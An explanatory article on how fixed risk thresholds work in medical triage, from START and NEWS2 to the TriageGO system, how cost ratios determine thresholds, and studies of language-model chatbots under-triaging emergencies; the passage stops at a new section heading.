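# Hard-coded thresholds in AI-assisted medical triage and clinician override

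## How triage software turns a score into a decision

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care or, when there is too little care for everyone, by who receives it. The practice comes from armies, which had always sorted their wounded in some way. Basu (2026) recounts in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that the French surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey, in the wars of the 1790s, introduced the rule of treating the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. Hospital emergency departments now apply much the same rule, with a nurse assigning each arriving patient an urgency level. Most American departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can safely wait).

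Triage software uses a patient's data to compute a risk score, a number that ranks patients or estimates the chance of a stated outcome. It then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the recommended or automatic action changes. The result can determine whether a nurse receives an alert, whether the patient joins a faster queue, or whether a ventilator becomes available. A threshold is hard-coded when software or a written protocol fixes it in advance and the treating clinician cannot change it. The clinician may still be free to override the threshold, which means acting against it for a particular patient.

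### Fixed numbers before software

Numerical thresholds in triage are older than any of these programs. Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the early 1980s, is a method for disasters with more casualties than rescuers. The rescuer sends everyone who can walk to one side, then counts the breaths of those who remain. If a casualty takes more than 30 breaths a minute, the rescuer tags them for immediate treatment and moves on. At 30 or fewer, the rescuer also checks circulation and whether the casualty can follow a simple command. The limit exists so that a person with little training can sort a stranger in under a minute, not because a casualty's medical condition changes between 29 and 31 breaths.

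British hospitals use a more elaborate scheme called NEWS2, described in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff take six routine measurements: respiration rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. The score is the sum of these points, plus 2 if the patient needs supplemental oxygen.

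The NEWS score has thresholds within it as well as thresholds applied to the total. An alert patient breathing ordinary air might have a respiration rate of 21, an oxygen saturation of 95%, a systolic pressure of 108, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 37.5°C. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives these measurements 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points, for a total of 5, though none of them is alarming alone. With a respiration rate of 20, the total would be 3, because the chart jumps from 0 points at 20 breaths a minute to 2 points at 21.

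The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) lets a registered nurse assess a patient with a total score of 1 to 4 and decide whether to do anything more. At 5, the nurse no longer has that choice and must immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment, and staff repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7, the nurse must contact a more senior doctor, and monitoring becomes continuous. A team with critical care skills also makes an emergency assessment and considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. A score of 3 on any one measurement also triggers a medical review, whatever the total.

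Risk rises with the score, but not in steps that match the triggers. The Royal College of Physicians cites data on 2,003 patients with sepsis. Of those who first scored 0 to 4 in the emergency department, 5.5% died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or more. Mortality roughly doubles at the first trigger, 5, but rises only slightly at the second, 7. The largest increase comes at 9, where the prescribed response does not change. Because these patients all had sepsis and staff were treating them, the figures are a poor guide to what would happen at each score without treatment. Still, they suggest that 7 is not a natural boundary in the illness.

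### TriageGO, from arrival to urgency level

NEWS2 is simple enough to calculate on paper. Machine learning changes how the score is calculated, but TriageGO, a system used in several American emergency departments, keeps much of the older approach.

Its developers at Johns Hopkins wanted to fix two weaknesses of the Emergency Severity Index. Two nurses can assign the same patient different levels, and the index puts close to 70% of patients at Johns Hopkins in level 3, which mixes people who will be in intensive care by evening with people who will be home in two hours. Basu reports that researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, later compared the assigned level with the care eventually needed in 5.3 million adult visits and judged the level wrong in 32.2% of them. Most of these errors were over-triage, which means ranking a patient as more urgent than the condition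 warrants (28.9% of visits). Under-triage, which means ranking a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, occurred in 3.3% of visits, or about 176,000 people.

The first version was a decision tree called HopScore. The team rebuilt it with machine learning and placed it inside the electronic patient record, using a grant from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The agency's project page, *HopScore*, describes the history. By 2017 the tool had replaced the older index at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The diagnostics company Danaher bought it in late 2022.

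Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works now. The triage nurse enters what a triage nurse would record anyway: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the main complaint and the vital signs. The program adds the active medical problems on file. From these a model estimates three probabilities:

- critical care, meaning that the patient will die in hospital or enter intensive care;
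- emergency surgery, meaning an operation within 12 hours of the decision to admit, discharge or transfer;
- admission to hospital for any reason.

The program then compares the probabilities with set thresholds. If the probability of critical care or of emergency surgery reaches its threshold, the program recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that level 2 began at a 5% chance of critical care. The program would recommend level 2 for a patient at 5.1%, but might recommend level 3, with a much longer wait, for a patient at 4.9%.

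TriageGO's actual cut-offs are not public. *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients* (Beckman Coulter, 2023), a white paper from the Danaher subsidiary that was then selling the product, includes a diagram of the cut-offs with the values removed "for proprietary reasons". It also charts the "targeted acuity distribution", the share of patients that the system should place in each level, which suggests that the developers chose the cut-offs at least partly to match those shares. That is a sensible aim in a crowded department, but whether a patient is placed in level 4 then depends on how many patients the hospital wants in its fast-track area as well as on how ill the patient is.

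The model also differs from one hospital to the next. Scott Levin, who led its development, explained why in *Electronic Tool, Clinical Judgment Replace Electronic Severity Index Triage System* (2017), a trade newsletter article. A patient who arrives by ambulance at Howard County General Hospital in Maryland is usually quite ill by that hospital's standards, whereas some people use the ambulance as transport to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Arrival by ambulance should therefore raise the estimated risk more at Howard County than at Johns Hopkins.

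Within seconds the nurse sees a recommended level and a few reasons in plain language. The program derives the reasons from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, so it can show that the patient's pulse or age raised the predicted risk. The nurse then assigns a level, which can differ from the recommendation. At Johns Hopkins in 2017, nurses accepted the recommendation 85% of the time and overrode it 15% of the time. Sophia Henry, the triage coordinator there, said that a patient may be a "rock-solid 4" on the data but look sicker in person. The 85% is hard to interpret because the nurses saw the recommendation before choosing, so it will include both independent agreement and deference.

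The level the nurse enters immediately affects where the patient goes next. Patients at levels 1 and 2 are evaluated immediately. Those at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, where they need no bed and leave quickly. Level 3 patients wait for a bed, often longer than anyone else. Levin and colleagues, several of whom work for the system's owner, report an association between the system and shorter stays at three emergency departments.

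### Counting the errors

Any threshold will flag some patients who stay well and miss some who deteriorate. Four terms describe how well a threshold performs, and they are easiest to tell apart in a table with invented figures. In this example, 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and the software flags everyone whose score is at or above the threshold.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
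|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the software flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome (40 of 135, or about 30%). About seven in ten of the alerts a nurse answers are therefore for patients who were not going to deteriorate. False alerts are this common, despite 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, because patients without the outcome outnumber those with it nineteen to one.

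If the hospital raises the threshold so that the software flags only 60 patients, 30 of whom deteriorate, positive predictive value rises to 50% and specificity to about 97%, but sensitivity falls to 60%. The model is as good as it was before. The hospital now misses ten more patients who deteriorate and has 65 fewer false alarms. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is, which can't be determined by counting errors.

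Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by predicting twice everyone's true risk. In a system like TriageGO, which compares probabilities with cut-offs, that error would make a 10% threshold take effect at a true risk of 5%. A NEWS2 total is not a probability, so calibration applies only when someone attaches a risk to it.

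### Alerts, urgency levels and rationing

Triage software may use a threshold to flag a patient, rank patients, or grant or deny treatment, and the same error rate means something different in each case.

An alert draws staff attention to a patient. If a NEWS2 total of 5 triggers a call to a doctor and the patient proves to be well, the call has taken up the doctor's time, and many such calls make staff somewhat less ready to respond. A score of 4 does not trigger an automatic call, but the nurse can still call the doctor.

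Urgency levels set the order in which patients are seen, which they could not do if a department put everyone in level 2. Each patient who moves up to level 2 makes someone else wait longer, so over-triage delays care for others even when it seems like harmless caution for the patient in question.

When treatment is rationed, the threshold determines who receives it. A protocol for a ventilator shortage may exclude patients above a certain score, and an organ-allocation program may rank candidates to decide who receives a liver. An error here harms an identifiable person and is often irreversible. A nurse can reassess a level 4 patient and correct the level an hour later, but a decision to withhold a ventilator can't be corrected after the patient has died.

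One scheme can serve more than one of these purposes. Rescuers using START apply its limit of 30 breaths a minute to decide whom to treat first, but they also deny treatment to a casualty who still isn't breathing after they open the airway. Staff can also put a threshold to a new use without changing the number. The Royal College of Physicians chose a total of 7 as the trigger for calling a critical care team to the bedside, but when the intensive care unit has one bed left, staff could easily start using the same total to decide who gets it.

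### Advice, soft stops and hard stops

Thresholds also differ in how firmly they bind the clinician. The loosest ones only trigger a recommendation, which the clinician is free to ignore. A soft stop blocks the clinician until they override it, usually by giving a reason, while a hard stop is one they cannot override alone. For instance, a surgeon in a national organ-allocation scheme cannot move their patient up the list on their own authority. Hard stops prevent more departures from the rule than soft stops do, including justified ones.

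TriageGO is close to the line between advice and a soft stop, which differ in whether the nurse must give a reason for overriding the recommendation. In 2017 the Johns Hopkins nurses recorded a reason for every override, but Beckman Coulter wrote in 2023 that nurses who disagree "can" enter one. In either case the maker leaves the decision to the nurse. *Study finds that new AI-enabled tool, TriageGO, is associated with improved triage* (2025), from Radiometer, another Danaher company, makes the examining professional responsible for the final level, with their own judgement as the primary factor.

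A threshold can be hard-coded without being a hard stop, which restricts how the clinician may respond. TriageGO's cut-offs are hard-coded for the nurse, who can neither change nor look up the values, but the result is only a recommendation.

NEWS2 restricts clinicians in only one direction. The Royal College of Physicians states that concern about a patient should always override the score if the professional at the bedside thinks it necessary to escalate care, but it gives no matching permission to ignore a high score. A nurse who is sure that a total of 7 is a false alarm must still make the call and leave the responding team to decide whether anything is wrong. For a nurse acting alone, a high score therefore works like a hard stop, although the barrier is a protocol and may not involve software.

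### Who sets the number, and who can change it

TriageGO's vendor and the hospital share the task of setting its thresholds. Hinson (2023), one of the developers, writes that such algorithms can be adapted to each site's patients, resources and "operational objectives", so a hospital's managers can influence the thresholds. Triage nurses have at most an indirect influence, through the reasons they give for disagreeing, which Beckman Coulter uses to improve later predictions.

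The Royal College of Physicians set the thresholds in NEWS2. Hospitals may build the score into electronic records, but the College insists that the alert thresholds "remain unaltered", and OCB Media, which runs the official training site, warns that an adapted chart can no longer be called NEWS. The argument for fixed thresholds is that staff move between hospitals, and before 2012 they kept meeting different scores with different triggers. Hospitals do control the response, meaning who comes and how fast, but their instructions for it can still depart from the national thresholds. Shah and Heathcote, in *The Use of a Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool*, a guideline for the Norfolk and Norwich hospitals, call for rapid medical assessment at a total "greater than 5", where the national trigger is 5 or more. This may just be loose drafting, but a nurse who took it literally would wait for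 a score of 6.

Central control also makes correction slow. Some patients with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide and do best at an oxygen saturation of 88–92%. Under the 2012 version of the score, such a patient, on oxygen and within that target range, could get 3 points for low saturation and 2 for the oxygen, and so remain permanently at the urgent trigger. Staff could not reset the chart, and they risked harming these patients if they gave more oxygen to lower the score. The 2017 revision added a second saturation scale for them. A competent clinician may switch a patient to it after a blood test has confirmed the condition, and must record the decision in the notes. Bedside clinicians still cannot change a threshold, but they can now choose between two scales approved by the College.

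A legislature can also set the threshold, either in a statute or by authorizing an agency to set it. Neither the vendor nor the hospital can then change it, and a clinician who thinks it is wrong for a particular patient has to find an exception in the law or wait for the law to change.

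## Deriving a threshold from the harms of missed cases and false alarms

The invented hospital with 1,000 patients avoided 65 false alarms by raising its threshold, but it missed ten more patients who deteriorated. If a missed case is more than 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the ten misses outweigh the 65 false alarms and the hospital should have left the threshold alone. The change took 75 patients off the list, and ten of them (13%) deteriorated. A hospital that considers a miss exactly 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm therefore has no reason to prefer flagging or not flagging a group at 13% risk, and it should flag any group at higher risk.

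The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a general rule in papers published in 1975 and 1980. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2026), Dominitz and Manski credit them with the first derivation and note that Charles Elkan derived the same threshold for machine learning in 2001.

### The formula

Suppose a clinician must either act on a patient or leave them alone, without knowing whether the patient has the condition. Let p be the probability that they do. Let H be the net harm of acting on a patient without the condition, meaning how much worse off that patient ends up than if the clinician had done nothing. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a patient who has it. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is

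pB − (1 − p)H.

This is positive when

p > H / (H + B),

and the right-hand side is the threshold. Dividing top and bottom by H turns it into 1 / (1 + B/H). Here B/H is the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 9 gives 10%, and a ratio of 99 gives 1%.

B measures how much acting helps a patient who has the condition, not how severe the condition is. If a disease kills everyone who has it, treated or not, B is zero and the threshold is 100%. In triage, the action is often just having a doctor see the patient sooner, and a patient whom the software misses is still in the waiting room. B is then the harm from the extra wait, which may be much smaller than the harm from the illness.

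If the model is calibrated, the right threshold doesn't depend on how common the condition is or how well the model ranks patients, although both affect how many patients cross it.

### A 6% threshold for ovarian cancer

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its inputs include the patient's age, a blood marker and several ultrasound features of the tumour. A high estimate leads to further surgery and specialist care.

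They measure cost as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 15 | 5 |
| Do not intervene | 95 | 0 |

The 5 is for complications of an unnecessary operation, such as a blood clot or a bowel injury. The 95 is for late diagnosis and for treatment by a general surgeon or gynaecologist instead of a cancer unit. Patients whose cancer is found in time still have a harm score of 15, because some die anyway and the treatment itself does harm.

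H is therefore 5 − 0 = 5, and B is 95 − 15 = 80. The threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. These harm values are estimates, and the threshold depends heavily on the one for true positives. If treatment worked so badly that 85% of patients with detected cancer still died or became severely ill, B would fall to 10 and the threshold would rise to 33%.

Two other ways of choosing a threshold don't require weighing the harms of missed cases and false alarms. One is to use the value that misclassifies the fewest patients, which is 31% in this dataset, and the other is to use the prevalence of cancer, which is 41%. The sensitivities and specificities below come from Wynants and colleagues, and the other columns come from applying their prevalence and harm weights to 1,000 patients.

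| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Unneeded interventions | Deaths or severe illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 41% | 83% | 88% | 70 | 71 | 121 |

The 6% threshold produces about 100 more errors than the 31% threshold, but 25 fewer patients die or become severely ill. Nearly all the extra errors are unneeded interventions, and on these figures those rarely cause serious harm, while missed cancers nearly always do.

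### What the data cannot settle

The three myths in the paper's title are that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data, that the threshold is part of the model, and that risk groups are more useful than the risks themselves.

The 31% threshold shows the problem with choosing whichever threshold gives the fewest errors in a dataset. This method implicitly treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unneeded operation, which few people would defend if it were stated openly. The threshold is also unstable, because another sample of patients would probably give a different minimum. In a perfectly calibrated model, weighting the two errors equally would give a threshold of 50%. The minimum fell at 31%, which suggests either that ADNEX understated mid-range risks in these patients or that chance moved it.

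A threshold is separate from the model, because the same risk estimate can inform different decisions. A risk too low to justify surgery might still justify an MRI scan. Even for a single decision, experts may disagree about the threshold or change their minds. In 2013 American heart associations lowered the accepted risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease, and a government task force later set a higher one. Wynants and colleagues cite analyses that found even the later threshold too low. They recommend that researchers report a model's performance across a range of thresholds, because its sensitivity depends on the threshold.

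If the threshold is 31%, a woman with a 30% risk of cancer falls into the same "low-risk" group as a woman with a 1% risk. She might well choose differently if her doctor told her the actual figure. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate and a group tied to a recommended action helps staff decide. Their objection to grouping is therefore weaker for triage than for most of medicine, but their objection to taking the threshold from the data still applies in full. A department that sets the cut-off for urgency level 2 so that a fifth of its patients fall into that level has also adopted a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, and it may not know what that ratio is.

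### Net benefit

Once someone has chosen a threshold, the same weights can show whether using the model is worthwhile. Vickers and Elkin proposed the measure, net benefit, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, per patient assessed:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / patients assessed.

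The odds t/(1 − t) equal H/B, so net benefit subtracts H/B of a true positive for each false positive. At the ovarian threshold, the odds are 5/80, or 1/16. Of 1,000 patients, ADNEX correctly flags 402 and wrongly flags 230, so its net benefit is (402 − 230/16)/1,000, or about 0.388.

That figure should be compared with the net benefit of not using the model. Operating on nobody has a net benefit of 0. Operating on everyone gives 410 true positives and 590 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.373. ADNEX at 6% is better by 0.014, equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 patients with no additional unneeded operations. ADNEX at 31%, with the same weights, has a net benefit of 0.355. A hospital that weighed the harms this way but used the error-minimizing threshold would therefore do worse than one that ignored the model and operated on every patient.

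Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, show how much the choice between two tests depends on the harm of a missed case relative to that of an unnecessary treatment. They imagine a disease that affects 20% of patients and two tests, one with 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity and the other with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a threshold of 5%, where a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test only 0.098, which is worse than treating everyone (0.158). At a threshold of 20%, where a missed case is 4 times as bad, the two tests tie. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy that averages the squared errors of the predictions, ranks the specific test higher regardless of the relative harms, because most patients don't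 have the disease.

### Running the formula backwards

Anyone who knows a threshold t can calculate the ratio it implies between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, (1 − t)/t, and judge whether that ratio is reasonable. For example, the American Society of Clinical Oncology has recommended considering a preventive drug for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. This threshold implies that the drug's benefit to a woman who would get cancer is about 59 times its harm to a woman who wouldn't.

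The exercise is more useful where nobody has stated a threshold. A chatbot that tells some people to go to the emergency department and others to see a doctor tomorrow behaves as if it had a threshold, although its code may contain no such number.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it with 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

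The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each of these 60 cases, they made 16 variants by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: A for monitoring at home, B for an appointment in the next few weeks, C for an appointment within two days, and D for going straight to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct levels, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

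Among the cases that were clearly emergencies, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses (52%), choosing C instead of D. It also over-triaged in 65% of the responses for patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. The 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage.

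In its explanations for the asthma case, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Since it had identified the warning sign, the failure may have been in how it responded to the risk.

### How Yamin and colleagues inferred the cost ratios

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate those two possibilities. They gave the same cases to six language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. In one query, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning harms or a decision. In a separate query, they asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department now.

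If a model answers yes for nearly every patient to whom it gives a probability above 20%, and no for nearly everyone below, it behaves as if its threshold were 20% and a missed case were four times as harmful as a false alarm. Models' actual decisions don't switch so sharply at one probability, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's decisions and took the probability at which yes and no were equally likely. The result depends on the model's own probabilities and doesn't require judging which patients were really emergencies.

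When the models were not told how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, the inferred ratios moderately to strongly favoured avoiding missed emergencies. The ratios varied between models and, for the same model, with the reasoning setting. A hospital that switched to a newer model or a cheaper setting could therefore change its threshold without intending to.

For ChatGPT Health, the researchers had only the published decisions, which they compared with probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service. On the 576 responses with a clear answer, the service caught about 48% of emergencies and had a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other models plotted caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. All of them ranked patients well, in that they would assign a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95%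 of the time. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an implicit preference against sending people to hospital, and less from failing to recognize who was ill.

Even on the least favourable reading of those ranges, another model would catch 29 more of the 64 emergencies than ChatGPT Health and send about 92 more of the 512 other patients to hospital. That is an improvement if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary trip, which most people would accept. But one in nine of these test cases was an emergency. If the figure among real users were one in a hundred and the error rates stayed the same, the other model would be better only if a missed emergency were more than about 39 times as bad. The test shows how ChatGPT Health balanced missed emergencies against unnecessary trips on these cases, but judging whether that balance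 was wrong also requires knowing how common emergencies are among its users.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

The researchers then told the models how bad each error was. In one prompt, they assigned a penalty of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected penalty. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit increased the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. When the researchers also counted borderline cases as emergencies, the increase was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

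GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio of harms closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to it when their reasoning was off, regardless of the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. Giving the threshold directly, as a probability of 0.09, worked about as well as giving the ratio.

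A company that put such a sentence in a chatbot's standing instructions would be hard-coding a threshold, since the user could not see or change it. The threshold would be looser than a cut-off in ordinary software, which the program applies exactly.

Yamin and colleagues caution that the inferred threshold does not explain the whole gap, because at the same false-alarm rate ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. They also suggest that the service may not have used a single, consistent ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. That would fit another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, which no threshold on risk would produce. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when the case had no test results and in none of the 16 when it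 included normal results, even though these had no bearing on the danger.

The researchers also could not reproduce the service, because the version that Ramaswamy's team tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed the service's instructions or safeguards. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence about how such a failure can arise than about how this one arose.

Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model estimates a 9% risk when the true risk is 27%. If it then applies a stated ratio of 10 faithfully, its decisions will match a ratio under 3. Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital instead pick the threshold that works best on a sample of cases its own clinicians have reviewed, but a small sample may not be enough. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chose thresholds this way for a related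 question, whether a patient had given enough information for a recommendation. The thresholds were set to cap false alarms at 10% on one set of cases, but the rates on new cases were 15% and 16%.

### The objection to the answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test produced some of the apparent failures. It required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and forbade it to ask questions, restrictions that real users don't impose.

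In their first study, the researchers wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When these three could answer in their own words, each recommended emergency care all 25 times. The other two models, both Claude, were right every time in both formats.

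Their second study, which tested six models on Ramaswamy's original cases, had the opposite result, so the rebuttal is weaker than it looks. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day. The scale has no level for that, so the judges (GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were also among the six models tested) had to put it under C, together with advice to wait up to 48 hours. Many of the free-text answers also made the advice conditional on something the patient was to check, which a test with one message and one reply can't follow up.

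The format has a large effect, but its direction varies, and free text didn't correct the models' failures on the original cases. The 52% figure looks unreliable as a general estimate for chatbots. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they haven't shown that it was safe. Their criticism also applies to Yamin's reanalysis, which forced every decision into a yes or no.

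A follow-up offers some support for separating the assessment of risk from the decision. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models. A simple classifier could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using a model's activity while it processed the case, whichever format the answer would take. That information was weaker when the model chose a multiple-choice letter. Multiple choice made the smallest model less accurate and appeared to make the other two more accurate.

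Newer models still differ on this kind of question. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

### Whose harms count

The formula takes H and B as given, but people who agree on the medical facts can still choose different values for H and B. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians' valuations tend to differ from patients', and hold that patients' valuations ultimately matter more. They suggest asking how many unneeded operations someone would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives the 6% threshold, while someone more worried about missing a cancer might accept 99, which gives 1%.

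False positives can also harm other patients. Where there is a long waiting list for specialist care, each one delays someone who needs it. If that delay did as much harm as the unneeded operation, H would double to 10 and the threshold would rise from 6% to 11%. The patient being assessed has no reason to want the higher threshold, but the people waiting do. Triage nearly always involves a queue, so a threshold based only on harms to the patient being assessed will usually be too low for the department as a whole. When the resource is a ventilator or a liver, the harm to the next patient may be death, and people who disagree about H are then disagreeing about how to ration it.

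The chatbot case has the same structure. Yamin and colleagues say that there is "no universally correct utility function", and that reasonable trade-offs could differ between a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer. They recommend that a system ask for the priorities or, failing that, apply a stated default that favours safety. This is sensible but leaves open who should set the priorities. If a parent counts a missed case as 100 times worse than a false alarm, other patients in the waiting room bear some of the harm from the extra false alarms.

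### One threshold for different patients

If the patient's own values should count, a single threshold is wrong for anyone whose values differ from those used to set it. Dominitz and Manski show that the resulting loss can be surprisingly large. They measure it as regret, the welfare lost compared with the best choice given the true risk. Maximum regret is the largest such loss across all the risks that could be true.

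They consider two groups of equal size. As an illustration, the right threshold might be 10% for the first group, who tolerate treatment well, and 90% for the second, for whom treatment is nearly as bad as the disease. A planner who must use one threshold for both might choose 50%. If everyone in the first group has a risk just under 50%, they all go untreated and lose about 0.4 each, on a scale where 1 is full health. If everyone in the second group has a risk just over 50%, they all get treatment and also lose about 0.4 each. If the planner instead has no risk estimates and treats all of the first group and none of the second, nobody can lose more than 0.1. In the worst case, perfect predictions with one threshold therefore lead to larger losses than treating by group without predictions.

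This happens only when the groups are very different. If two groups are equal in size and their right thresholds are symmetric around 50%, those thresholds must be further apart than 25% and 75%. It also depends on knowing nothing in advance about the risks. In a simulation with four groups, the best single threshold had a maximum regret of 0.28 with correct predictions, compared with 0.20 for using no data. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk rose from each group to the next, the single threshold's maximum regret fell to 0.15. Most patients in an emergency department want roughly the same thing, so a single threshold probably does them much less harm than the two-group example suggests.

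A system can also keep one threshold and treat groups differently by adjusting their scores. Adding 40 percentage points to the first group's risk and subtracting 40 from the second's would make a 50% threshold correct for both. NEWS2 similarly has a second oxygen scale for patients with chronic lung disease, which changes their points but leaves the trigger at 5. But adjusting scores works only for differences that someone has recorded. Vital signs don't show a patient's dread of surgery, and a triage nurse seldom has time to ask about it.

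### Uncertain risks and uncertain benefits

Often a patient's risk is known only as a range. Suppose the threshold is 6% and the risk is between 2% and 20%. The true risk could be up to 4 points below the threshold, which would make acting a mistake, or up to 14 points above it, which would make not acting a mistake. The loss from a mistake is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold, so acting has the smaller maximum regret. The general rule, which Charles Manski derived in 2018, is to act when the midpoint of the range, here 11%, is above the threshold.

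The benefits may be just as uncertain. Dominitz and Manski consider a simplified case where treatment always neutralizes the disease and has the same side effects for everyone. A treated patient's welfare is U, on a scale where a healthy untreated patient has 1 and an ill untreated patient has 0. The threshold is then 1 − U, so treatment is right when the risk and U add up to more than 1. If U comes from a survey, it is an estimate, like the risk. Instead of treating both estimates as true, Dominitz and Manski recommend choosing the prediction method, the estimate of U and the cut-off for the sum together to minimize maximum regret. They formulate this problem but do not solve it numerically.

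The midpoint argument also applies when the risk is known and only U is uncertain. If U could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95, the right threshold is between 5% and 25%, and 15% has the smallest maximum regret. A committee might instinctively average the corresponding cost ratios, 3 and 19, instead. That would give a ratio of 11 and a threshold of about 8%.

Manski showed in 2009 that a planner who may treat identical patients differently can minimize maximum regret by treating some and not others whenever either choice could turn out to be right. Splitting the group limits the loss whichever choice proves wrong. A hard-coded threshold rules this out, and many clinicians would be glad of that, because they would otherwise have to tell one of two identical patients that chance decided their treatment.

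A more basic objection is that the worst case may be very unlikely. If a clinician has good reason to think that the risk is near 3%, with only a remote chance that it is 20%, the midpoint rule does not use that knowledge. The ordinary formula, with a best estimate of 3%, would lead to no action. Dominitz and Manski reply that a rule with small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the true risk is. This argument is most persuasive when nobody has a sound basis for saying which values are likely. The midpoint rule's result also depends on the chosen range. If the upper limit had been 8% instead of 20%, the midpoint would have been 5% and the rule would have been not to act.

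## What happens to a fixed threshold when patients, staff or instruments change

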